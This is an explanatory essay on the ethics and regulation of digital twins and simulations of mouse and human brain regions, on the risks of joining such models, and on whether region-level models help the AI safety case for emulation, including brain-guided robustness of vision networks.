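Butlin and Lappas admit that strong incentives may defeat voluntary principles, and they expect legislation to become necessary. There is a recent precedent in AI safety, where, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter, the company Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge in early 2026. It had pledged never to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.

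### Birch's proportionate precautions

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes that policymakers act without first settling whether a system is sentient. They would instead ask whether it is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither". To count as a candidate, a system needs evidence that makes sentience a realistic possibility and is detailed enough to show what might harm the system and what precautions would help. An investigation priority doesn't meet this standard yet, but further research could plausibly show that it does.

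Birch applies this test to brain emulations. Mice, zebrafish and adult insects are candidates, so he would also count a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of one if it showed the behaviour that made the animal a candidate. This argument doesn't apply to a model of visual cortex, because the model has no behaviour of its own. The model could still be a candidate if it had something that worked like a brainstem, or if training had produced something like a global workspace. The mouse twin has neither, and nobody could say what would be good or bad for it.

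A candidate can be regulated without being banned. For organoids, Birch suggests either a ban on the particular type that is a candidate or an ethical review that weighs harms against benefits. For AI, he proposes licences for companies that try to create candidates or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. Licensed companies would follow a code of practice, which might require them to justify their work to an independent panel, publish any signs of sentience immediately and disclose how many candidates they had created.

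He wants citizens' assemblies to judge whether such measures are proportionate. The assemblies would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with how society treats similar risks.

Lakhany objects that Birch's framework can't both guide action and stay neutral between theories of consciousness. Birch accepts that one can reasonably believe all living things are conscious, yet his criteria exclude plants. The same dilemma arises for a simulated cortex, because very simple models may qualify if any reasonable theory can make a system a candidate, but giving some theories less weight means the test is no longer neutral.

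Another commentator, Zuradzki, wants Birch to justify, for each kind of case, the view that overlooking sentience is worse than seeing it where there is none. This matters for brain models because restricting a harmless one could lead to more experiments on mice, which are much more likely to suffer.

### Sandberg's rule and a piece of cortex

Sandberg's rule is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. The implications are fairly clear for an emulated mouse. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg wants researchers to give their virtual subjects painkillers and a high quality of life. Researchers would also have to consider whether shutting down a conscious program harms it.

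The rule doesn't strictly apply to the mouse twin, because the twin isn't an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. But Cision's *Can software suffer?* quotes Sandberg's broader conclusion that there is a pressing need for "computational modellers to safeguard against software suffering", so a cautious modeller might apply the rule to other models too.

A sufficiently accurate biophysical simulation of V1 would fall under the rule, but it isn't clear which mental properties to assume it has. If the original is V1 cut off from the rest of the brain, the hemispherotomy results suggest that it has little or no experience. If the original is V1 as it works in an awake mouse, it contributes to seeing, but we would normally say that the mouse sees, not its V1. Someone who accepts Lamme's theory might reply that the visual areas have everything experience requires, and that the simulation could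 have experience too.

Sandberg's rule turns a question about software into a question about an animal. This helps much less when the original is a piece of cortex than when it is a whole mouse, because most people already have a view about whether mice can suffer, but nobody knows what, if anything, a piece of cortex experiences.

A simulation of a whole cortex raises a further problem, because it could resemble a failed emulation of a whole brain. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". If a whole-brain scan missed the brainstem, the resulting software might be the same as a deliberate model of everything except the brainstem. If the failed emulation could have experiences that create a duty of care, so could the deliberate model, whatever its builder intended.

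### Laws and guidelines

None of these four proposals is law. The existing rules mostly protect the animals and people who supply the data.

In the European Union, Directive 2010/63/EU has governed animal experiments since 2013. It protects live vertebrates other than humans, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses. A laboratory needs authorisation before it can record from mice, and the authority has to weigh the expected harm to the animals against the benefits. This protects the mouse under the microscope but not a model fitted to its recordings. The directive doesn't treat brain tissue as an animal either, although scientists who kill a mouse for its tissue must do so humanely. (In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, but laboratories with Public Health Service funding must follow a policy that covers all live vertebrates.)

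The directive could encourage the use of twins, because it requires scientists to replace procedures on live animals, wherever possible, with scientifically satisfactory methods that don't use live animals. If a twin can reliably screen images, an authority could reasonably ask why a laboratory wants to show a mouse every image.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research has guidelines for research on organoids. When it revised them in 2021, the society saw no evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids that would justify special review. It advised researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids mature or when joining several together. The guidelines concern living cells, so they don't cover a software model of the same tissue.

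Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that in early 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a coalition of unions, faith groups and AI researchers each called for a global ban on AI personhood.

Whether a model of mouse cortex counts as AI depends on each law's definition. Even if it does, a law denying AI personhood doesn't stop anyone from building the model or legislators from protecting it. Laboratory mice aren't legal persons, but animal research law still protects them. A law declaring AI nonsentient would be a greater obstacle to protection, because it would contradict the reason for protecting the model.

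None of these laws and guidelines mentions brain models. Birch and Sandberg discuss brain emulations in their proposals, but they mainly have whole animals in mind.

### Three models under the rules

The table shows how the wording of each rule applies to three models. The first is the mouse twin watching a film, and the second resembles the Fugaku simulation. In the third, the simulated brainstem gives the cortex cycles of sleep and waking, and the cortex controls a simulated body.

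| Rule | Open-loop twin of visual cortex | Biophysical simulation of a whole cortex | Cortex model with a brainstem model and a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's moratorium | Allowed, unless the builder seeks consciousness or knows of a risk | Banned if the builder thinks a simulated cortex might be conscious | Banned, unless the builder doesn't believe software could be conscious |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles | Probably outside them | Assess in stages; pause if it seems conscious | If it is likely to be conscious, build it only to help protect conscious systems, and with safeguards |
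| Birch's framework | Neither a candidate nor a priority | Investigation priority | Sentience candidate |
| Sandberg's rule | Not an emulation | Covered if accurate enough, but with unclear implications | If accurate enough, treat it much like the living animal |
| Directive 2010/63/EU | Protects the recorded animals only | Protects the animals that supplied data only | Protects the animals that supplied data only |
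| Stem cell guidelines | Don't apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| US state personhood laws | No personhood if it counts as AI; no limit on building it | Same | Same |

The proposals are fairly lenient towards the twin and strict about the third model. The whole cortex is the hardest to classify because it lacks a brainstem but includes areas involved in the unpleasantness of pain and many of the connections a workspace would need. It is a priority for investigation because tests of how it selects and broadcasts information could change its status.

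### Where the rules are too broad or too narrow

Some of the wording would cover ordinary neuroscience. Birch's licences would apply to work with "even a small risk" of creating a candidate, which could include many simulations of cortex. His brainstem rule also extends to artificial equivalents. If a regulator applied it to software, a sleep researcher might turn a cortical model into a candidate by adding a few equations that switch it between sleep-like and wake-like activity. Birch accepts that a licensing scheme might have to cover a lot of harmless work, and considers this tolerable if the requirements are moderate.

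The rules also fail to cover some cases that seem more worrying. Metzinger's ban concerns "post-biotic" systems, so it would probably not cover the living human neurons that Cortical Labs connected to *Doom*. Someone who agrees with Seth that only living things are conscious could build all three models in the table without knowingly risking artificial consciousness. Birch's licences are for companies, which leaves out universities and the hobbyists who run fly brain models at home.

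Sandberg's rule has a different gap because it applies only to emulations. A team could train a large network on recordings from a whole mouse brain until it predicted the animal's neural activity and behaviour, then give it a simulated body. The network might have goals and respond to injury, but it wouldn't be an emulation if its internal workings differed from the brain's. The abilities of such a model matter more than how closely it copies a brain.

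### Whether to exempt region-level models

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by explicitly exempting models of single brain regions. The best argument for this is consistency, since society lets researchers restrain and kill mice, which are sentience candidates, to learn about vision. It would be strange to forbid them to run a model that is far less likely to suffer and might spare some of those mice. An exemption would also let laboratories assess their models and publish the results without risking a ban.

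The main argument against exempting single-region models is that "region" is the wrong category. The brainstem is a region, and on Merker's and Solms's theories it is the most worrying one to simulate. A builder could also add a component that learns from rewards, or run the model in a simulated body, without adding another brain region. Two exempt models might also need a permit if someone connected them.

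Birch argues that rules should stay ahead of the technology and take account of where it could credibly lead. An exemption that is harmless for the digital twins of 2026 might be hard to withdraw once many laboratories and companies rely on it.

The case against exempting every region-level model is stronger, but it doesn't justify licensing every twin. A regulator could exempt models that run only in open loop and have no brainstem, workspace, pain or reward circuits, or functional equivalents of these. The mouse twin and the Allen V1 simulation would qualify. A brainstem simulation would not, despite its small size, and neither would a whole cortex. For exempt models, laboratories would only have to publish a short description of the model and how they run it. The exemption would end as soon as someone added an excluded component, closed the loop or connected the model to another one.

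## Joining separately permitted models

A rule that exempts single-region models has to deal with people who connect them. This problem is less urgent while models are hard to connect, and connecting digital twins is still quite hard. Nobody appears to have joined two finished twins of different regions so that each responds to the other. According to The Transmitter's essay on neural foundation models, most results so far concern one region, and researchers don't yet know whether they can integrate recordings from the whole brain.

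### Connecting a thalamus twin to the visual cortex twin

Suppose a builder has the mouse twin of visual cortex and a second twin of the visual parts of the thalamus, fitted to electrode recordings from other mice. She can run both on the same film and compare their predictions, but this doesn't connect them. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) describes similar pooling, in which no model affects any other. The team ran 11 models, each fitted to a separate set of recordings, on the same films and combined the predictions into a "virtual population" with 116,705 responses. They warn readers not to treat the virtual population as a simultaneous recording of several areas.

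The builder first needs a shared time step to connect her two twins. The cortex twin produces a prediction every 33.3 milliseconds. If the thalamus twin works in steps of 10 milliseconds, the two line up only every 100 milliseconds. In a real brain, a signal travels between the thalamus and the cortex in a few milliseconds, so it could go back and forth several times in that period. A joined model with 100-millisecond steps couldn't represent which region acted first. Filling in values between the cortex twin's frames would shorten its steps but add no information, so she would do better to refit the cortex twin to electrode recordings.

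Next, she needs a mapping between the regions. The recorded neurons come from different animals, so no thalamic neuron in one twin has a real connection to any cortical neuron in the other. She has to map patterns of activity instead. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *NeuroPaint*, a method in which a network summarises each area's activity as a small set of numbers called factors. The factors mean the same thing in every mouse, and a transformer learns how the factors of different areas are related. Factors also make the mapping much smaller. Connecting 2,000 thalamic neurons directly to 10,000 cortical ones would take 20 million weights, while going through 20 factors for each region would take about 240,000.

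If u stands for the factors of the thalamus and v for those of the cortex, the joined model has the form

u(t+1) = F(film(t), u(t), B v(t))

v(t+1) = G(A u(t), v(t))

A is the mapping from thalamus to cortex and B is the feedback from cortex to thalamus. Neither twin has an input for the signal it would now receive. The cortex twin's core also already performs the thalamus's processing, so feeding it thalamic activity would apply that processing twice. The builder therefore has to retrain the early layers.

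This retraining requires recording both regions at the same time. Suppose a film is shown repeatedly, and the thalamus responds with s + e and the cortex with s + d, where s is the usual response to the film and e and d vary from one showing to the next. Separate recordings reveal s but not whether e and d rise and fall together, which would provide much of the evidence of a connection.

Not every mouse has to supply every region, however. In one test, Xia and colleagues used recordings from 20 mice and eight brain areas, including three parts of the thalamus and one visual area. Each session covered only three to seven of the areas. During training, they hid up to 60% of the recorded areas and had the network reconstruct them from the others. The factors for a completely withheld area predicted its activity better than two existing methods did, although the team still needed some of the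 withheld recordings to convert the factors into the activity of particular neurons. An earlier model, from *Towards a "Universal Translator" for Neural Dynamics at Single-Cell, Single-Spike Resolution*, also learned by reconstructing hidden regions, but it could model only areas recorded in the same session.

The method assumes that areas are related in the same way in all mice. It also learns from undisturbed activity, so the builder would still have to silence the thalamus in real mice to find out whether A and B describe how the regions affect each other.

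Biophysical simulations are easier to connect than digital twins. A spike in one simulation can open channels at a synapse in another, just as it does within a single simulation, so the builder needs only a list of connections and delays. She would have to guess most of that list, so the joined system would run but probably not give accurate results. Regulators should therefore expect joined simulations before joined twins.

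### Models that cover several regions from the start

Many researchers avoid these problems by building one model of several regions. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, describes a transformer that models how people's brains respond to images, trained on scans from very powerful fMRI machines. It can predict the response to an image or use part of a scan to fill in the missing activity. It can also simulate an experiment that would be impractical in people. After the model predicts every region's response to an image, the user can change the prediction for one region and have the model predict how the others would respond.

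Adeli checked these simulated responses against correlations between regions in people who saw the same image repeatedly. Noema matched the correlations more closely than a simple linear model did. Repeating the image was a sensible precaution, since changing it might by itself make two regions vary together. But attention and arousal also vary from one viewing to the next and can affect both regions, so the match doesn't show that disturbing one region of a real brain would have the predicted effect. Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses, which is reasonable.

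Stronger evidence comes from stimulating a brain. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used models of higher visual cortex to choose which images to show monkeys and where to stimulate their brains. The models' predictions were associated with shifts in the monkeys' responses.

Other models have explicit connections between regions, taken from maps of the brain's wiring. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Wang, 2026) reviews such models of human, macaque, marmoset and mouse cortex. One simulates a monkey trying to detect a very faint image. On single trials, activity in the model's prefrontal cortex jumps suddenly, but the timing varies, so the average across trials is a smooth ramp. Wang considers another model, by Klatzmann and colleagues, the first realistic model of primate cortex to implement the global workspace theory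 of consciousness. Wang wants to combine wiring maps with training on many tasks. In an early version, reported so far in a conference poster, a network constrained by macaque wiring learned to compare two shapes seen a short time apart.

The type of connection matters as well as its location. Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, modelled whole brains of humans, macaques and mice. They represented each region as a simple oscillator. In a standard form of such models, a region's activity z changes according to

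dz_j/dt = (a + iω_j) z_j − |z_j|² z_j + Σ C_jk (z_k − z_j) + noise

The constant a is slightly below zero, so a region left alone would gradually stop oscillating. The region's natural frequency is ω, and C_jk is the strength of the connection from region k to region j. A positive C_jk pulls region j's activity towards region k's, and a negative C_jk pushes it away.

Modellers usually allow only positive connections. Luppi and colleagues fitted one version with that restriction and another without it, and compared how well each reproduced the correlations between regions in each subject's fMRI scans:

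| Species | Positive connections only | Positive and negative connections |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macaque | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mouse | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The improved models also fitted other people's scans better, so they hadn't just learned the noise in one person's data. Between 25% and 40% of the connections were negative, and these tended to run between distant regions. The team cautions that a negative connection may not mean that one region inhibits another, since differences in blood flow or delays between regions could have the same effect. Still, joining two accurate models with only positive connections may produce a combined model that behaves quite unlike a brain.

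### Joined organoids

Biologists already join models of separate regions in living tissue. They fuse two or more organoids into an assembloid so that the neurons can connect. When they fuse a thalamic organoid with a cortical one, fibres grow in both directions, according to *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders*. *Diencephalic organoids* reports that the thalamic neurons also begin to fire in synchrony. With a gene variant linked to seizures, both regions fire too synchronously, which researchers could not have studied properly in either organoid alone. These assembloids contain a simple form of the loop that Aru, Larkum and Shine consider central to consciousness, although the tissue is immature.

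In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory joined four organoids into a human pathway for sensing pain. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* describes the chain, which runs from sensory neurons through spinal cord and thalamus to cortex. A chemical that normally causes pain triggered a coordinated response along the chain. Removing a sodium channel that people need to feel pain disrupted synchrony between the organoids.

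The assembloid includes the sensory pathway for pain but not most of the emotional one. According to Neuroscience News' *Lab-Grown Nerve Circuit Recreates Human Pain Pathway*, it lacks brain regions critical to the discomfort of being in pain. An outside expert, Bannister, told The Scientist that assembloids like this "cannot model the pain experience". She would like researchers to add the pathway that carries signals from the brain back to the spinal cord. That would make the assembloid more useful for pain research, but it would also leave less reason to think that it cannot experience pain. Adding an organoid that worked like the amygdala would weaken that reason further.

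### How separate tests can miss a property of the whole

An auditor who checks each model separately can miss information that only the combination contains. A linear decoder already fails on two units whose values match when a mouse is in distress and differ when it is calm, if each unit is 1 or −1 equally often in both conditions. If one unit belongs to model A and the other to model B, even the most flexible decoder can't detect distress from either model alone. In terms of mutual information, with V as the mouse's state,

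I(V; A) = 0, I(V; B) = 0, I(V; A and B) = 1 bit

Synergy is information that is available only from two sources together. Luppi and colleagues found more of it in their models with negative connections, so the concept is relevant to brain modeling as well as mathematics.

Activity can also persist in a joined system when it would die out in each part. Let x and y be the activity of two regions:

x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t) + 0.4 y(t)

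y(t+1) = 0.6 y(t) + 0.4 x(t)

On its own, region x loses 40% of its activity at each step, so a starting value of 1 falls to about 0.006 after ten steps. If the regions are connected and both start at 1, they stay at 1 indefinitely. Mejías and Wang (2022), in *Mechanisms of Distributed Working Memory in a Large-Scale Model of the Macaque Neocortex*, found the same effect in a much more realistic model. Its areas could keep a memory active together even when none could alone. If a rule required each permitted model's activity to die out once its input stopped, two models could both pass and still keep each other active when connected.

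Combining models can satisfy the indicators of consciousness just as easily. Connecting a V1 simulation to someone else's simulation of the higher visual areas could give it the feedback that Lamme's theory requires. Separate digital twins of vision, hearing and touch have no workspace, but a programmer could create one by giving them a shared memory with limited capacity. The most worrying case is a cortex simulation connected to a small model that regulates its arousal, which would combine the two things that Birch and most cortical theorists think matter.

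### When two parts form one subject

None of this shows that a joined system is a subject of experience. It might contain one subject, two or none. On global workspace theory, the answer depends on whether the parts share a workspace. A one-way connection from a thalamus twin to a cortex twin wouldn't create a shared workspace, and neither would a memory that both models write to but neither reads. If each model already had its own workspace, it is less clear on this theory how much the two would have to exchange before they counted as one.

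Integrated information theory (IIT) has a sharper rule. Many overlapping groups of parts in a system may have a φ above zero. Under IIT's exclusion rule, as Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) present it in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, only the group with the highest φ is conscious, and nothing that overlaps with it is. Suppose two brain-like chips have φ values of 5 and 4, and a thin cable between them gives the whole a φ of 1. There are then two subjects. If engineers add more cables until the whole has a φ of 6, there is only one, and neither chip is a subject any longer. (The values are invented.)

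Under integrated information theory (IIT), a tiny change to a connection could replace two subjects with one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects in *Tononi's Exclusion Postulate Would Make Consciousness (Nearly) Irrelevant* (2014) that a conscious being could then lose its consciousness by becoming part of something slightly more integrated, without behaving any differently. IIT's rule is also impractical for regulators. Calculating φ, its measure of integration, requires comparing ways of cutting the system, and even 100 units can be divided in two in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. For programs on an ordinary computer, the connection between two models is irrelevant under IIT because only the hardware counts.

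Human patients offer some evidence about how much connection a single subject needs. The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, joins the two halves of the cortex, and surgeons have cut it in some people with severe epilepsy. If a word appeared to the left of where such a patient was looking, only the right hemisphere received it. Because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, the patient typically said he had seen nothing, but his left hand could pick out the object the word named. Sperry (1968) concluded in *Hemisphere Deconnection and Unity in Conscious Awareness* that these patients had two separate streams of consciousness.

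Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) disagree in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness*. They tested two patients who could not compare pictures on opposite sides of their visual field, but who could report whether and where something had appeared on either side, using speech or either hand. The surgery leaves the brainstem intact, so Merker could say that there was only ever one conscious subject. Other researchers suspect that one hemisphere picks up cues from what the other makes the body do.

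A thin connection can be enough to coordinate the two hemispheres. In *Full Interhemispheric Integration Sustained by a Fraction of Posterior Callosal Fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) found that activity in the two hemispheres was largely uncoordinated after the corpus callosum was completely cut, but close to normal in a patient who had kept about a centimetre of it. However, a connection doesn't always merge two subjects into one. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains are joined at the thalamus. Their family reports that each girl can sense some of what the other sees and feels, yet they have different preferences and argue with each other.

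These cases all start with brains that are already conscious, so they provide little evidence about whether joining two models that aren't subjects could create a subject. The best guide to that is probably what the joined system can do that its parts couldn't, such as broadcasting information or regulating its own arousal. But the cases do count against any rule based on the size of a connection. A regulator who allowed only narrow links between models would have no good reason to think that these keep the models separate.

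### Four ways to regulate connections

A regulator could assess the running system instead of the model file. The system would include everything that exchanges signals during a run, such as other models, a shared memory or a simulated body. To find the system's boundary, an auditor could disturb one part and see what else changes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a thorough version of this test on a simulated fly. For each of 24 regions, the researchers drove all the region's neurons for three seconds and counted spikes in every other neuron. If two parts each change when the other is disturbed, they form a loop, and the auditor should assess them together.

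Disturbing one part at a time can miss what that part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) discusses an experiment on a motor area whose left and right halves are both active while a mouse plans a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Either half could hold the plan and restore it in the other, so an auditor who silenced only one might wrongly conclude that it played no part.

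A second option is to license connections. European law on medical devices offers a precedent. A company that sells several approved devices as a set has to verify that they are compatible, and if the combination goes beyond what the devices were meant for, it counts as a new device and needs its own assessment. The same could apply to brain models. A licence should be necessary only for connections that add feedback between regions, a shared workspace, arousal, rewards or a body. A program that draws graphs of a twin's output, for example, should not need one.

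The third option, a limit on combined coverage, is the simplest to state. A regulator might allow joined models to include at most 10% of a brain's neurons. But the number of neurons is a poor measure of risk. The brainstem contains a small share of them, so a brainstem simulation would easily pass. Regions also differ in how much they matter to the rest of the brain. *State of Mind* (2026) describes a model that forecasts activity across the human cortex from the previous three minutes of activity. Of the 100 cortical patches its forecasts relied on most, 38 were in the default-mode network, 20 in a control network, and 19 in visual areas. A patch can help with forecasts without causing activity elsewhere, but the result doesn't support counting all regions equally.

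The table applies these three options to some possible systems, taking 70 million neurons as a whole mouse brain.

| Joined system | Assess the running system | License risky connections | Limit coverage to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven pooled models of visual cortex | No concern, because the models don't interact | No licence needed | Allowed |
| Twins of visual cortex and thalamus in a loop | Check for sustained activity and a cortex-thalamus loop | Licence needed for the feedback | Allowed |
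| Twins of three senses with a shared memory | Check for a workspace | Licence needed for the memory | Probably allowed |
| Allen V1 simulation with a brainstem simulation | Treat as a possible sentience candidate | Licence needed for the arousal signals | Allowed |
| Fugaku cortex simulation on its own | Check for a workspace | No licence needed, because its builders joined nothing | Forbidden, at about 14% |

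The coverage limit allows the V1 simulation with a brainstem, the system that most needs scrutiny. Licensing connections would not cover a team that builds a large model all at once, without joining separate models. Assessing the running system avoids both problems, but it takes the most work and expertise.

The fourth option is a register, which wouldn't forbid anything. Laboratories would list each model's regions, inputs, outputs and time step, and report any joined system they ran. This would be cheap, and it would let one laboratory warn another that a planned combination might matter. But it would also help anyone who wanted to join models find compatible ones.

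### Openly published weights

All four options work best when a regulator knows who has the models, and often it doesn't. Meta has released the TRIBE v2 model and its code. The team that made personal models of 6,986 people also plans to publish its code and settings, according to UA.News' *Scientists create 6,986 digital brain models to study dementia*. Anyone who downloads two models can write a program to connect them, as hobbyists did to give fly connectomes a body.

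Joining models may soon require little programming skill. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries, gives the agents TRIBE v2 and a model of the worm *C. elegans*. They can remove connections, change the strength of synapses and choose which of the worm's neurons to include. Joining models isn't part of the test, but writing an interface between them is a similar kind of task.

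A duty to assess the running system could still apply to a person at home, but nobody else would know about the run. Very large simulations are easier to monitor because they need a supercomputer or a data centre, whose operators could ask customers what they are running. A finished twin needs only a graphics card. Universities, companies, funders and journals could insist on licences, which would cover most serious research, but a hobbyist could ignore them. A coverage limit would fail whenever a user combined two models that were each below it. The register would contain the original models but not what other people had built from them.

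Once a model is public, the regulator loses most of its control over which other models people connect it to, so the decision to publish matters most. Before releasing a model, a laboratory should ask what it would add to the models already available to download. Another twin of visual cortex would add little, and withholding it would greatly hinder research. A working simulation of the upper brainstem could add arousal, and perhaps feeling, to every public model of cortex. Even if that simulation had passed every test on its own, it would be better to share it only with vetted researchers, as Butlin and Lappas recommend for systems that may be conscious.

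## Whether region-level models keep the alignment case for emulation

Leaving out the brainstem, the pain circuits and a body makes a model less likely to suffer, but it may also remove what first interested AI safety researchers in brain emulation. The safety case for emulation consists of several claims that rely on different parts of the brain, so how much the omission weakens the case depends on the claim.

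### The claims behind the safety case

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review how neuroscience might make AI safer. They give three reasons for favouring emulation, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An emulated person should have human motives and values. People have long experience of reasoning about other people, so they should be able to predict an emulation better than an unfamiliar kind of AI. And emulation requires so much scanning equipment that everybody should see it coming and have time to prepare.

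Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. Human motives include aggression and the desire for power. Nobody has experience of a person who thinks much faster than everyone else. Progress could also speed up suddenly if crude emulations helped to build better ones. But they add that emulation only has to be safer than the other routes to general AI. They also mention a workshop that rated emulation as the least feasible neuroscience approach to AI safety, but potentially the most useful.

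A more specific proposal is to copy alignment researchers and run the copies faster than a living brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* introduces a debate on this idea by suggesting that an uploaded human might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

Two other claims don't require copying anyone. Brain recordings might make AI perception more reliable, and studying the brain's circuits might show how evolution built social motives such as compassion, so that engineers could build something similar into AI.

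The table lists the eight routes in Mineault and colleagues' survey. Robustness means coping with unexpected or hostile input, specification means getting a system to do what people intend, and assurance means checking that it does. Mineault and colleagues use "simulation" for attempts to reproduce a mind along with all its safety-relevant properties. The last column is not from the survey.

| Route | Safety problem | Could a model of one region be enough? |
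|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems with digital twins | Robustness | Yes |
| Build embodied digital twins | Simulation | No |
| Build detailed biophysical models | Simulation | No |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Probably for perception, probably not for values |
| Infer the brain's loss functions (what its learning tries to reduce) | Specification | Perhaps, if the region is a source of motives |
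| Scale up models of human cognition | Simulation, assurance | No brain model needed |
| Train AI through stages like those of evolution | Specification | No brain model needed |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance | No brain model needed |

### Copied values and predictable minds

A model of visual cortex cannot have human values, because it has no desires. It also can't do alignment research at any speed. Both would require a model of at least most of a brain.

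Adding more fitted regions may not help either. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that people expect an emulation to have human values because it copies the algorithms of a human brain. Filling a gap with machine learning replaces part of that copy with a part chosen only because it works. The essay imagines an emulation that matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts because its learning rules aren't human. A digital twin consists entirely of fitted parts, so even excellent twins of every brain region would together give little reason to expect a human's values.

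Region-level models support part of the claim about predictability. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a good twin of human sensory systems would let an AI system predict what a person perceives. A robot could use these predictions to estimate whether someone had noticed it. Current models of human brain scans may be too crude for this, since Strawa found that TRIBE v2 barely distinguishes left from right. Knowing what people see is also only part of knowing what they will do, and trusting an emulation as one trusts a friend requires knowing what it cares about.

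### Training machine vision on brain data

The robustness claim suits region-level models best. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make. In one of Mineault and colleagues' examples, an invisible change to a photograph of a chihuahua leads a network to label it a microwave. To find such a change τ, an attacker maximises the network's error ℓ on an image x with the correct label y:

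τ = argmax ℓ(f(x + τ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a sum over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, with the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the label.

Animals don't seem to have this weakness, so several teams have trained networks to process images more as a visual cortex does. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at photographs. The team included Tolias and Sinz, who later worked on the mouse twin. The recordings were noisy, so the researchers fitted a predictive model, a forerunner of the digital twin, and used its cleaner predictions as training data instead.

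They then calculated how similar the predicted responses were for millions of pairs of images, and penalised the classifier when its own similarities differed. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

L = L(labels) + λ Σ [S_net(i, j) − S_mouse(i, j)]²

where S(i, j) is the similarity of the responses to images i and j, and λ sets how much matching the mouse matters.

Others used monkeys. Dapello and colleagues (2020) placed a model of V1 in front of an ordinary network. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) describes a network that learned to classify pictures and predict V1 responses at the same time. Dapello and colleagues (2023) matched a network to neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area that is important for recognising objects. Mineault and colleagues collected the gains in accuracy over similar networks without brain data:

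| Study | Neurons | Test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 in mouse V1 | Random noise | 12.9–22.5 |
| Dapello and colleagues (2020) | 102 in macaque V1 | Strong adversarial attack | 18.1–37.1 |
| *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* | 458 in macaque V1 | Distorted images | 9.0 |
| Dapello and colleagues (2023) | 188 in macaque IT | Weak adversarial attack | 9.6–20.9 |

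These gains are large, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods.

Some of the benefit of training a network to match brain recordings comes from the brain data itself, and some comes from simply having an extra constraint. Researchers separate the two by shuffling the recordings, so that the network has to match responses to the wrong images. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (2022) reports that shuffled monkey data improved ordinary accuracy as much as real data did, but that real data gave more protection against attacks.

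More recent work shows that the choice of region matters. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed networks matched to seven areas of the human visual system. Robustness rose from the earliest area, V1, to the later ones, and matching networks to shuffled data didn't have this effect. A twin of mouse V1 may therefore cover one of the less useful regions for this purpose.

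Shao and colleagues also tested a popular explanation, that training on brain data makes a network rely on coarser patterns instead of fine texture. The more robust networks did rely more on coarse patterns, and also on a middle band of detail that people use to recognise objects. Reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. But networks trained directly to use that band became no more robust, and sometimes less. Training networks to use coarse patterns helped only modestly. The networks evidently learn something else from the brain data that nobody has yet identified.

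Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, used no brain data but borrowed the principle that noise in cortical responses is correlated between neurons. They measured how adversarial attacks shift the activity inside a small network, added noise with the same correlations as those shifts, and retrained the later layers. Retraining with this noise makes those layers less sensitive to changes in the directions in which attacks push the activity. Under a moderately strong attack, the network classified 54% of clothing pictures correctly, compared with 26% when the noise had no structure. However, stronger noise made the network less accurate on unaltered pictures, and the correlations that protected against one natural distortion, such as motion blur, did little against most others.

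### Comparison with standard robustness training

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter images to fool the network and train it to label them correctly. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues still considered this the most successful kind of defence. But the most robust networks took as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people on small photographs.

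To see whether brain data could compete, they ran a simulation in which a robust "teacher" network stood in for the brain. Student networks learned to classify simple one-dimensional patterns, and the team then attacked them. With the smallest amount of training data, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels, and matching the teacher's internal activity | 62% |
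| Adversarial training | 68% |

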